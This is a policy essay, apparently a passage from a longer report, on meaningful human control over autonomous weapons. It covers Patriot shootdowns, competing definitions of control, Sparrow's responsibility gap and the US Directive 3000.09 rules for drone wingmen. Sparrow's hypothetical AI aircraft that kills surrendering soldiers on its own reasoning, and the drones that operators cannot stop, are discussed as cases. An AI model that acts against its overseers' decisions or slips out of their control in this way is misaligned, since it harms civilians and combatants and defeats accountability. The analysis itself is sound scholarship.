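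| Supervisor | Friendly aircraft spared | Friendly aircraft fired on | Missiles let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has independent information | 37 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Guesses | 20.5 | 20.5 | 4.5 |
| Defers to the system | 1 | 40 | 0.2 |

All three supervisors have the same button. The one who guesses spares 20 aircraft but lets half the missiles through, which no commander would accept for long. The one who defers achieves almost nothing, although an official could truthfully say that a person approved every shot.

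People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A human veto would not have prevented the shootdown, because the people holding it wanted to fire. Combat systems could guard against this by requiring both the software and the operator to agree before firing. Such systems would miss more incoming missiles, however, since a mistake by either could stop a necessary shot.

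Operators sometimes have no time to veto an engagement. Hawley accepts a high level of automation against a mass ballistic missile attack, because an operator who tried to judge each missile would be overwhelmed. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its approval for every engagement, even in self-defence. This made another mistaken shot much less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can obtain approval. The Patriots fired no more missiles in the campaign, and luckily Iraq launched no more that they needed to stop.

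The obvious compromise is to require consent when the sky is full of friendly aircraft and switch to automatic fire when a mass attack begins. Nearly every track would then be hostile, so a track that the machine classified as hostile would probably be one. But someone could give up the power to stop an engagement without realising it. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, the officer at the command centre had a veto until he gave an order that he thought was only a precaution. Everyone who can give orders to such a system has to know which mode it is in, and the display has to make clear that in automatic mode an order to make the system "ready" is an order to fire.

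## A planned air strike: testing definitions of meaningful human control

Patriot crews had at most a minute to decide what was on their display. But in a planned air strike, other people have usually chosen and assessed the target before the pilot takes off. Merel Ekelhof, whose research drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 targeting practitioners, describes such a strike in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog. A piloted F-16 drops satellite-guided bombs on a military compound. Although no AI agent is involved, it is hard to say who exercised judgement, so the strike is a good test for definitions of meaningful human control.

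### What the pilot decides

Before the flight, the pilot receives a target package. It describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended number and type of bombs, and a forecast of cloud and heavy rain at night. It also estimates that harm to civilians will be low if the pilot follows the planned precautions. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted the target.

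The pilot then works through the six steps of the kill chain, but there is little to decide at any of them. Finding the target means flying to the right place. Fixing it would normally mean confirming what it is, but the pilot can't see through the cloud and relies on the earlier vetting. Tracking a building takes no effort. The legal part of the targeting step happened on the ground, and because the risk to civilians is low, commanders may let the pilot strike without asking again. Once the jet is in range, a computer suggests when to release the bombs. The pilot presses a switch to release them (aircrew call this "pickling"), and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates. Other people may have to check later what the bombs hit.

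When a target turns up during a flight, the pilot may know even less. Controllers pass on only what the pilot needs for an effective attack, and Ekelhof writes that this may not include the type of target.

Ekelhof's example shows that an ordinary strike can leave the pilot with almost no part in judging the target. She constructed it from her research and is not reporting a particular mission, so it can't show how often pilots have this little to decide. She concludes that control is distributed among many people, and that it makes more sense to ask whether the military organisation controls its critical targeting decisions than whether the pilot controls the bomb. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* extends the point to autonomous weapons, over which designers and campaign planners also exercise control.

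If an autopilot flew the same route and released the same bombs, the same analysts, lawyers and commander would still have judged the target. The air force would lose a pilot who might notice that the coordinates looked wrong, or who might refuse to release the bombs. A pilot's check is worth having, but it is much less control than people usually imagine when they hear that a pilot was in control.

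Distributed control has its own weakness. Because everyone can rely on someone else, a dozen conscientious people can work on a strike without any of them judging it as a whole. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this happens. The person who estimates casualties feels the commander forced an unrealistic figure on them, the commander believes the information was good, and everyone blames flaws in the target file.

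### Three definitions

Article 36 set three requirements in 2013, and noted that there might be others. First, the operator and others responsible for planning the attack must have adequate information about the target area, why any specific object is proposed as a target, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that setting. Second, a human operator must take a positive step to start the attack. Third, those who assess the information and those who carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

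Control must also extend to individual attacks. One attack may include several specific targets, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each require timely thought about the target, the context and the likely effects.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from the weapons that armed forces already use. They reject any definition that would outlaw weapons nobody objects to. A committee of robotics critics had proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Their own conditions are these:

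1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

An operator may rely on other people's decisions, but not blindly, and each person is responsible for their own part. The drawback of basing the definition on current practice is that any careless part of that practice will also count as meaningful human control.

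In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) instead draw on the philosophy of free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if it came from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a process that includes machines as well as people, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

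The tracking condition requires the system to respond demonstrably and verifiably to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between a person and the result. It must therefore also respond to the facts those reasons depend on. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if children were present. The system tracks that reason if it would detect children when they were there, would not report them when they weren't, and would change its behaviour accordingly.

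Being right most of the time is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed very good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame that person for those effects. This understanding can come before the harm, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of an earlier decision to drink.

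Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. A commander can satisfy both while knowingly using an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and is then clearly guilty.

### A bomb, a missile and a loitering munition

The definitions can be compared by applying them to the F-16 strike and to attacks with two other weapons. One is an AIM-120 radar-guided missile that a pilot fires at a contact beyond visual range. The other is a loitering munition such as the Harpy, which searches an area until its sensors detect something that matches a stored description.

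| | F-16 strike | Radar-guided missile | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Passes if the planners' knowledge counts | Passes if the contact is well identified | Probably fails |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Passes | Passes if the operator knows the area and the weapon well enough |
| Tracking | Doubtful if nobody can see the compound | Passes in an empty sky, doubtful in a crowded one | Passes only where nearly everything it might attack is a proper target |
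| Tracing | Passes | Passes if the pilot understands the missile's radar | Passes if someone understands its limits and expects to answer for it |

Horowitz and Scharre themselves discuss planned strikes and long-range missile shots, and find human control in both. The other entries apply the definitions to cases that the sources do not work through in this form.

Whether the F-16 strike meets Article 36's definition depends on who must have the required information. The group requires information for the operator "and others responsible for attack planning", which could mean that each person needs all of it or that they need to have it all between them. If they can pool it, the strike easily meets the definition. If the pilot must have all of it, a strike by a pilot with a full target package may meet the definition, but a strike by one who was only given coordinates in flight does not.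 Ekelhof quotes a later statement by the group that pressing a "fire" button when a computer indicates, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any real sense.

Tracking is the only condition that casts doubt on the strike even when everyone has read the file. If a bus full of children drives into the compound an hour after the last check, the people and machines together will respond only if someone is watching the compound and can reach the pilot by radio. Otherwise, the bombs will land there. In cloud, the pilot contributes almost nothing to tracking, but a drone with a camera flying below the cloud might contribute a lot. The definition from philosophy therefore requires, in practice, that someone keep watching the target until the bombs are on their way.

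With the missile, most of the judgement comes before launch, when the pilot decides that the contact is an enemy. After that, its radar responds to reflections, which an airliner also produces. The snow problem arises here too, but the pilot can deal with it by firing only when nothing else is near the target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this in their example of a self-driving car that can't cope safely with cyclists, which may still be under control if it has its own lane.

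The definitions differ most over the loitering munition. When a person launches it, nobody knows which object it will attack, so nobody can have the information that Article 36 requires about a specific object. The group accepts that a person will always set some limits on the mission, but considers such limits "clearly not sufficient". Horowitz and Scharre could approve the same launch if the operator had good reason to think that any attack the munition made would be lawful.

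Whether the operator has good reason depends mostly on the area. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, an article that shares its title with Article 36's paper, describes an American munition designed to search 33 square miles for missile launchers and armoured vehicles. Suppose such a munition mistakes one civilian truck in 200 for a launcher. If it passes over $n$ trucks and its errors are independent, the chance that it mistakes at least one is

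$$1-0.995^{\,n}.$$

The chance is 1 per cent with two trucks in the area and 18 per cent with 40. The weapon and the operator's training are the same in both cases, so it is misleading to call the weapon itself controlled or uncontrolled. An operator who has counted the trucks is making an informed decision about a risk, but not about a target. Article 36 wants people to decide on the target, and a better sensor wouldn't change that.

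### Sparrow's responsibility gap

All three definitions are partly attempts to make sure that someone is responsible when a weapon kills the wrong people. Sparrow argued in 2007 that with sufficiently autonomous weapons nobody could be. In his example, an aircraft flown by an advanced AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not made a mistake. It knows that they are surrendering and has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too costly. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. The argument runs as follows:

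1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict or control a system that learns from experience.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the weapon chose its own target and the officer's orders did not determine that choice.
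4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine can't suffer.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so using such weapons is unethical.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that if no one accepts responsibility for killing enemies, we treat them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. The premise also has a practical basis, since courts can't punish war crimes without identifying a culprit. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to answer for them.

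Sparrow's argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the easiest to doubt. An officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place and is responsible when they do. Sparrow agrees that an officer is also responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks this changes once the weapon is "really" choosing, but he concedes that the meaning of "really" choosing is somewhat mysterious. The agents in the X-62A and the Gripen E can surprise their developers, but nobody has shown that they choose in a sense that would excuse the officer who sent them. Sparrow himself wrote that the autonomous weapons of his day were still comparable to other long-range weapons, so his argument gives no reason to condemn the missile or the Harpy.

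Lawyers can reply more directly with the doctrine of command responsibility, which Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces to the trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1945. Under the present doctrine, as Jenks and Roff (2022) summarise it in *AI Enabled Weapons*, commanders are criminally liable for violations by their subordinates that they could have foreseen, even without evidence that they shared the subordinate's guilty state of mind. Applied to Sparrow's example, this would make the officer responsible for failing to foresee or prevent the bombing, even though the machine chose the target.

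Command responsibility doesn't fit perfectly, because it assumes a subordinate who has broken the law, and a machine can't form criminal intent. Jenks and Roff think the doctrine will have to change. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to adapt command responsibility and the law on accessories to cover AI. They prefer this to strict liability, under which a person can be guilty without fault. Bo wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so predictions of how courts would respond are largely guesswork.

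Even if adapted, the doctrine of command responsibility would not cover a failure that the commander could not have foreseen. If an aircraft with a good test record bombs surrendering soldiers for the first time, the commander may have had no way of predicting it. If the commander sends the aircraft out again the next morning without finding out why, a second such bombing is foreseeable, and the doctrine could cover it along with other repeated failures and neglected warnings.

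Heller (2023) doesn't think such a remainder counts against autonomous weapons. As Bo presents his argument, a soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no crime either, so the gap matters only if it is bigger than the one with human soldiers. Bo answers that we shouldn't be content with the existing gap, and that failures that better procedures would have prevented are often called "mistakes". Both points seem right. Heller's comparison defeats the claim that any gap is intolerable, and Bo gives a good reason not to use today's wars as the standard.

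Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap that is more likely in practice than Sparrow's and doesn't require a machine that acts for its own reasons. The programmers know what a weapon can't do but assume that commanders will use it sensibly. The commanders know that they will be blamed but have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. No single person both knows the weapon's limits and expects to be blamed for its use. Better training would close this gap, and so would a rule requiring developers to explain the weapon's limits to the officer who will use it.

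### The nearest person takes the blame

After real accidents, blame often falls on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility falls on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

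Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on was wrong. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

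Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes. She chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. The US Navy's decision to blame the crew of the *John S. McCain* fits the pattern, but the Patriot shootdowns fit it less well because the official inquiries did not scapegoat the crews.

If the compound turned out to be a school, the F-16 pilot would be an obvious candidate for blame because they dropped the bombs, even though almost everyone else involved had known more about the target. A fighter pilot who approves a drone wingman's request to fire is in much the same position. Sparrow foresaw a similar problem for pilots who rely on software to identify aircraft as friend or foe, and asked whether we could still hold them responsible if the software was wrong.

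A government could make matters worse while trying to solve Sparrow's accountability problem. The quickest way to guarantee that someone is accountable is to name an operator in advance. But Article 36 requires information as well as accountability, and the tracing condition requires a person who both understands the system and expects to answer for it. If a government adopts only the accountability requirements, it will have someone to blame for every accident but no more control than before.

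### Fewer mistakes, or a person who decides

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement as a soldier, beginning with a human error. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was with his US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

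He concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, and a soldier on a city street has to judge whether a child crouching by the road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He grants that software might have spotted a contradiction in that day's reports, and that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places, such as at high altitude or over the open sea.

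That last concession covers much of air combat, and may be too broad. A sky with few aircraft is simpler than a street, but the crews that shot down the Tornado, the F/A-18 and the Iranian airliner all misidentified the aircraft.

Ramos's story could also support the other side. An exhausted officer under fire believed several sources that agreed with each other but were wrong. Heller argues that people in combat trust too readily, cling to first impressions and act on fear and anger, and that machines without these weaknesses should identify targets more accurately.

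Bo objects that armed forces don't publish rates of human error in targeting, so there is nothing to compare a machine's rate with. She adds that a machine's accuracy on test data may not hold in a new war, and that most military AI works with people, so human and machine errors combine. She cites a report by the magazine +972 on Lavender, a system that Israel has used to identify people as targets in Gaza. One source told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was male. Such an error can't sensibly be attributed to the human or the machine alone, and automation bias makes it more likely. These are strong reasons to doubt current claims that machines are more accurate, but they don't show that machines can never be. For a narrow task such as recognising a type of aircraft, testers could measure both human and machine error rates.

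But Ramos mostly argues that a person should make the decision to kill and answer for it. That claim doesn't depend on who makes fewer mistakes. Suppose human crews wrongly attack 10 targets in every 1,000 and software would wrongly attack 6. Anyone who cares only about errors should choose the software. People who still insist that a person decide are accepting four more wrongful attacks per 1,000, and they owe the victims a good reason. If the software wrongly attacked 15, both views would favour the human crews. So as long as machines make more errors, people can oppose autonomous weapons without working out which view they hold.

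One reason to want a person to decide is respect for the people killed. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, returned to this idea while also making an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some settings. A reply from the same year, *Robots and Respect* (2016), rejects his claim that autonomous weapons express less respect for enemies than accepted weapons do. The F-16 strike supports the reply. The pilot never sees the people in the compound, and it is hard to see what respect a bomb dropped through cloud expresses. Sparrow could fairly answer that somebody at headquarters at least considered who was there, but somebody could consider this just as carefully before launching a loitering munition.

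Article 36 gives a legal reason, arguing that the laws of war have force because people who could break them repeatedly choose not to. A machine that can only follow its program doesn't choose to comply, and nobody would want to deploy one that was free to commit war crimes. If machines took over these decisions, the law would no longer rest on individuals' moral decisions. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the people who write the program and launch the weapon still choose whether to comply. However, their choices are more removed from each attack and cover many attacks at once, which is a loss if the circumstances of each attack matter.

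The two claims conflict less if the software and a person must both approve each attack. This rule would stop some justified attacks but might have saved the Iranian airliner. In the example above, suppose the software blocks half of the crews' 10 wrongful attacks. The remaining five are fewer than the software would make alone, and a person has still decided on every attack that goes ahead. Ramos, who thinks software could have flagged the contradictions in his reports, would presumably accept this rule.

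Meaningful human control is not possible when there is no time for a person to decide. Its absence is morally easier to accept when defending against incoming missiles, because shooting down a missile kills nobody, provided the target really is a missile. A close fight with a crewed fighter may leave just as little time, but the target aircraft has a person aboard.

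## Directive 3000.09: the US rule on human judgement

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's standard for human involvement in the use of force. The Department of Defense issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. It binds the armed forces but is not a statute, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

The directive covers weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy, including those on aircraft with a pilot aboard. It does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed aircraft or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion presumably covers software that only recommends targets to people, such as the Maven platform involved in the Minab strike.

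### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. An "operator-supervised" weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let an operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

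The semi-autonomous category is wide enough to include weapons whose software can find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator selects and decide when to fire. The operator may also select a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A model of aircraft does not count as a specific group, so a pilot who orders a drone to attack any fighter of a given type has left the selection to the drone.

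A weapon's category can also depend on how people use it. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. If they fire it carelessly into a crowded sky, it might home in on something nobody selected.

The directive's definitions don't depend on how well the operator chooses. Under them, a pilot who taps every symbol the software colours red has selected each target.

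### What "appropriate" requires

The central rule requires designers to build these weapons "to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Because it says "allow", the rule governs design and does not oblige anyone to judge each attack. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that such judgement does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise it when deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

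The directive's other requirements make the phrase more specific. Testers must run realistic tests against adaptive enemies and look for unanticipated behaviour. If developers change the software after the first operational tests, testers must check that critical safety features still work. Engineers must also be able to reprogram the weapon quickly. These last two requirements are hard to meet together. Helsing produced a new version of its Centaur agent about once a week, which would leave little time to test each one thoroughly.

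The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so any numbers would be in other documents.

Displays must make clear to trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will. They must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is right, such a display could have prevented it, because the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" would have seen that they were about to fire.

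The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement. They must also periodically review whether operators and commanders understand a weapon's limits, including what an enemy could do to it. In principle, these requirements address the complaint that Patriot crews learned only rote drills, but their effect depends on what instructors test before they sign the certificate. The directive leaves that to the services.

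### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs unanimous approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
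| Human judgement | The design makes it possible in the planned use | Demonstrations show that the weapon, displays, doctrine and training make it possible |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Faults | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Engineers have shown that they can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

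In the first review, the officials also check that the weapon is designed to finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intends, and that its design and the plan for using it account for risks to anything that is not a target.

Formal development begins only after early design work, and "fielding" means operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments. An early prototype can therefore fly, and even fire, before the first review. An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Replacing one company's mission software with another's on a drone wingman might be such a change, but the directive does not specify how different the new software must be.

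Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act as autonomous weapons.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against urgent or mass attacks. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel targets.
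4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which would presumably include a radar jammer.

A new weapon that worked like Patriot in automatic mode would fit the second exemption if it protected a base from incoming missiles. The exemption makes sense because missiles arrive fast and have nobody aboard. But it depends on what the weapon is meant to shoot at, and in 2003 Patriot killed three airmen when it was meant to shoot at missiles. The testing and training requirements would still apply to the new weapon, but the three senior officials would not have to check that they were met.

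The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, at the request of one of the officials who conduct them. The directive puts no time limit on a waiver. The waiver clause mentions only the reviews and their checks. Separate parts of the directive require testing and a legal review, so on a plain reading a waiver doesn't remove those requirements.

### One drone wingman in three settings

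Suppose an F-22 pilot directs a drone wingman armed with radar-guided missiles against crewed enemy aircraft. The drone's software has three settings. In the first, the pilot picks each target. In the second, the drone picks targets inside an area marked on a map, and the pilot can stop it. The third works the same way, except that nobody can stop the drone.

| Setting | Category | Senior review? |
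|---|---|---|
| Pilot picks the target | Semi-autonomous | No, if the drone has no intended autonomous mode |
| Drone picks, pilot can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, unless it only carries out exempt defensive tasks |
| Drone picks, nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Yes |

A drone with all three settings needs both reviews even if the pilot always uses the first, because the directive requires them for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. But the classification depends on the intended mode, so if the Air Force intends never to let the software pick targets, officials could classify the drone as semi-autonomous and skip the reviews, even if the software is able to pick them. The directive makes combatant commanders, who lead US forces in the field, responsible for not using the drone any other way without approval.

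Jamming can change the category of the second setting. The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of failure, and an operator-supervised weapon must let the operator intervene even when the weapon fails. A drone that keeps choosing targets after losing contact with the pilot does not meet that definition, so it belongs in the third row of the table. To stay in the second row, it would have to stop selecting targets when the link drops or give the pilot another link for stopping it.

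The pilot also needs enough time. Most missiles can't be called back, so the pilot has to intervene before launch. If the pilot takes $t_n$ seconds to notice the drone's choice and $t_d$ seconds to judge it, and the stop command takes $t_c$ seconds to arrive, supervision works only if

$$t_n + t_d + t_c < t_f,$$

where $t_f$ is the time between the drone's choice and the launch. With five seconds to notice, four to judge and one for the command, the pilot needs ten. A drone that fires after eight seconds is supervised on paper only. Its designers could make it wait for 15 seconds, at the risk of missing some shots. The directive does not set a minimum time, so the reviewers would have to ask for these figures.

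The defensive exemptions leave a larger gap. The second exemption plainly covers the drone in the second setting if it shoots down a missile heading for the F-22. The third exemption covers a supervised drone that defends itself and, unlike the second, is not limited to urgent or mass attacks. An enemy fighter is military equipment, so it is arguably materiel even with a pilot in the cockpit. On that reading, a supervised drone designed to choose and shoot down crewed fighters that threatened it would need no senior review. The drafters may not have intended this, but the text does not rule it out.

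The third setting is hard to reconcile with other parts of the directive. The definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons without a human override. But operators must have procedures to deactivate a system's functions, and the Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. Reviewers could disagree about whether a drone that switches itself off after ten minutes meets these requirements, and the directive leaves that decision to the three officials.

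### What officials promise

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons and does not contain the phrase "in the loop", though public assurances often suggest a stricter rule. After flying in the X-62A in 2024, Frank Kendall told the Associated Press that there would always be human oversight when weapons were used. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that officials insisted humans would always be in control, while experts expected faster machines to push people into supervisory roles.

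Such assurances may accurately describe an air force's plans. The Air Force said a person authorised the YFQ-44A's first missile shot in July 2026, which is consistent with having a person in the loop. But the directive would also have allowed a supervised drone to choose the target if senior officials had approved it or an exemption applied. Keeping a person in the loop for drone wingmen is therefore a choice that a later Air Force secretary could reverse without breaking or changing the directive.

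Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved the 2023 text, was more careful, saying that year that a human is always responsible for the use of force. A commander can be responsible for a drone that nobody can stop, so her statement is compatible with all three settings.

### The case for a flexible standard

When the 2023 directive came out, Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote two papers discussed earlier, ran the Pentagon office that handled requests for senior review. In a 2025 War on the Rocks article, he called it a myth that US policy requires a human in the loop. The main argument for flexibility comes from his 2015 paper with Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the original directive. They argued that a strict definition of human control could outlaw accepted weapons such as homing missiles.

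A fixed rule would also fit some tasks badly, because a crew under mass missile attack has far less time to judge than a commander planning a strike. Even with a single drone, a person might reasonably leave the timing of a shot to software but not the choice of target. A person can also be in the loop without exercising any judgement, as the Patriot crews showed. The directive's requirements for training and displays address that problem better than a rule requiring someone to press a button.

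Horowitz and Scharre helped make the policy they were defending, but their argument can be judged on its merits. It is a good argument against requiring a person in the loop for every weapon, but a weaker one against a narrower rule, such as requiring a person to select any aircraft with people aboard before a drone attacks it. Such a rule would not affect missile defence and would still allow a pilot to fire a homing missile at a chosen fighter.

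Human Rights Watch objects that the policy leaves too much to the department's discretion. In its 2013 briefing paper, the group treated the original directive as effectively a moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, but one that was temporary and that senior officials could waive. It also judged the 2023 version inadequate and wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control.

"Moratorium" was too strong a word, since the 2012 directive also let senior officials approve such weapons. But the complaint about discretion is sound. Flexible standards such as "reasonable care" work tolerably well in court because an independent judge hears both sides and publishes the reasons. Under the directive, the department that wants the weapon also decides what level of human judgement is appropriate, and doesn't have to explain its decision to the public.

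### What outsiders cannot check

When officials decide that a weapon is exempt from senior review, they are supposed to document the decision. The directive does not require them to publish these decisions, the outcomes of reviews or the use of waivers. Bajak reported in 2023 that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

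Outsiders therefore can't tell how the Air Force has classified the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, or whether either has been through a senior review. If neither has, the Air Force may intend pilots to select every target, or officials may have interpreted an exemption broadly. Outsiders also can't learn what error rate reviewers accepted for any weapon, how much time its operators have to intervene, or whether reviewers have ever rejected one, so they can't tell whether the policy stops dangerous weapons or approves everything.

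Congress gets somewhat more information than the public. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to the defence committees on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the 2026 act. These arrangements let legislators question officials but do not make the answers public.

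There is indirect evidence that practice doesn't always follow written standards. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged that some of the Pentagon's AI projects, which include weapons, do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Both senior reviews require consistency with the department's AI principles, so reviewers should in theory catch such lapses, except in weapons that are exempt from review.

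Some secrecy is justified, for example about what a drone does when it loses its link. But an annual count of reviews, refusals, exemptions and waivers would be of almost no use to an enemy, and it would at least show whether the process ever stops a weapon.

### An overdue revision

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the defence secretary, 90 days to issue an update, until 3 September, and requires a review of the directive every year. No new version had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest available. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without releasing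 it.

The memorandum does not specify which parts of the directive should change. The update must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and follow the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which officials could cite to shorten the senior reviews or widen the exemptions. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed".

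A strict reading of that definition would exclude the drone that nobody can stop, while a loose one would allow it as long as engineers could correct its software between missions. The memorandum holds commanders accountable but does not mention human judgement over the use of force. It is also meant to prevent suppliers from disabling military AI, an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

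Just Security argues for modestly updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. The drone example suggests that a new version could start by settling whether a crewed aircraft counts as materiel, how a weapon's category changes when it loses its link, and how much time a supervisor needs.

### What Congress may put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law through the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Liang reports that the committee, which finished its draft on 10 June 2026, largely endorsed the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and write the existing review process into statute, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by itself.

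The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate levels of judgement. The directive's central rule only requires designs that allow such judgement, although the AI principles the directive incorporates also commit personnel to appropriate judgement and care when they develop, deploy and use AI. The draft would also require weapons to let operators supervise them and intervene, give operators adequate monitoring data, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control.

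These requirements would be hard to reconcile with the third drone setting. They might also conflict with the other settings, because the operator of a YFQ-44A has no stick or throttle. Much would depend on whether ordering the drone to return home counts as manual control.

The committee's text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI. A pilot can't monitor a drone that has lost its link, so a literal reading would require the drone to stop attacking or return home whenever it was jammed, which an enemy could exploit.

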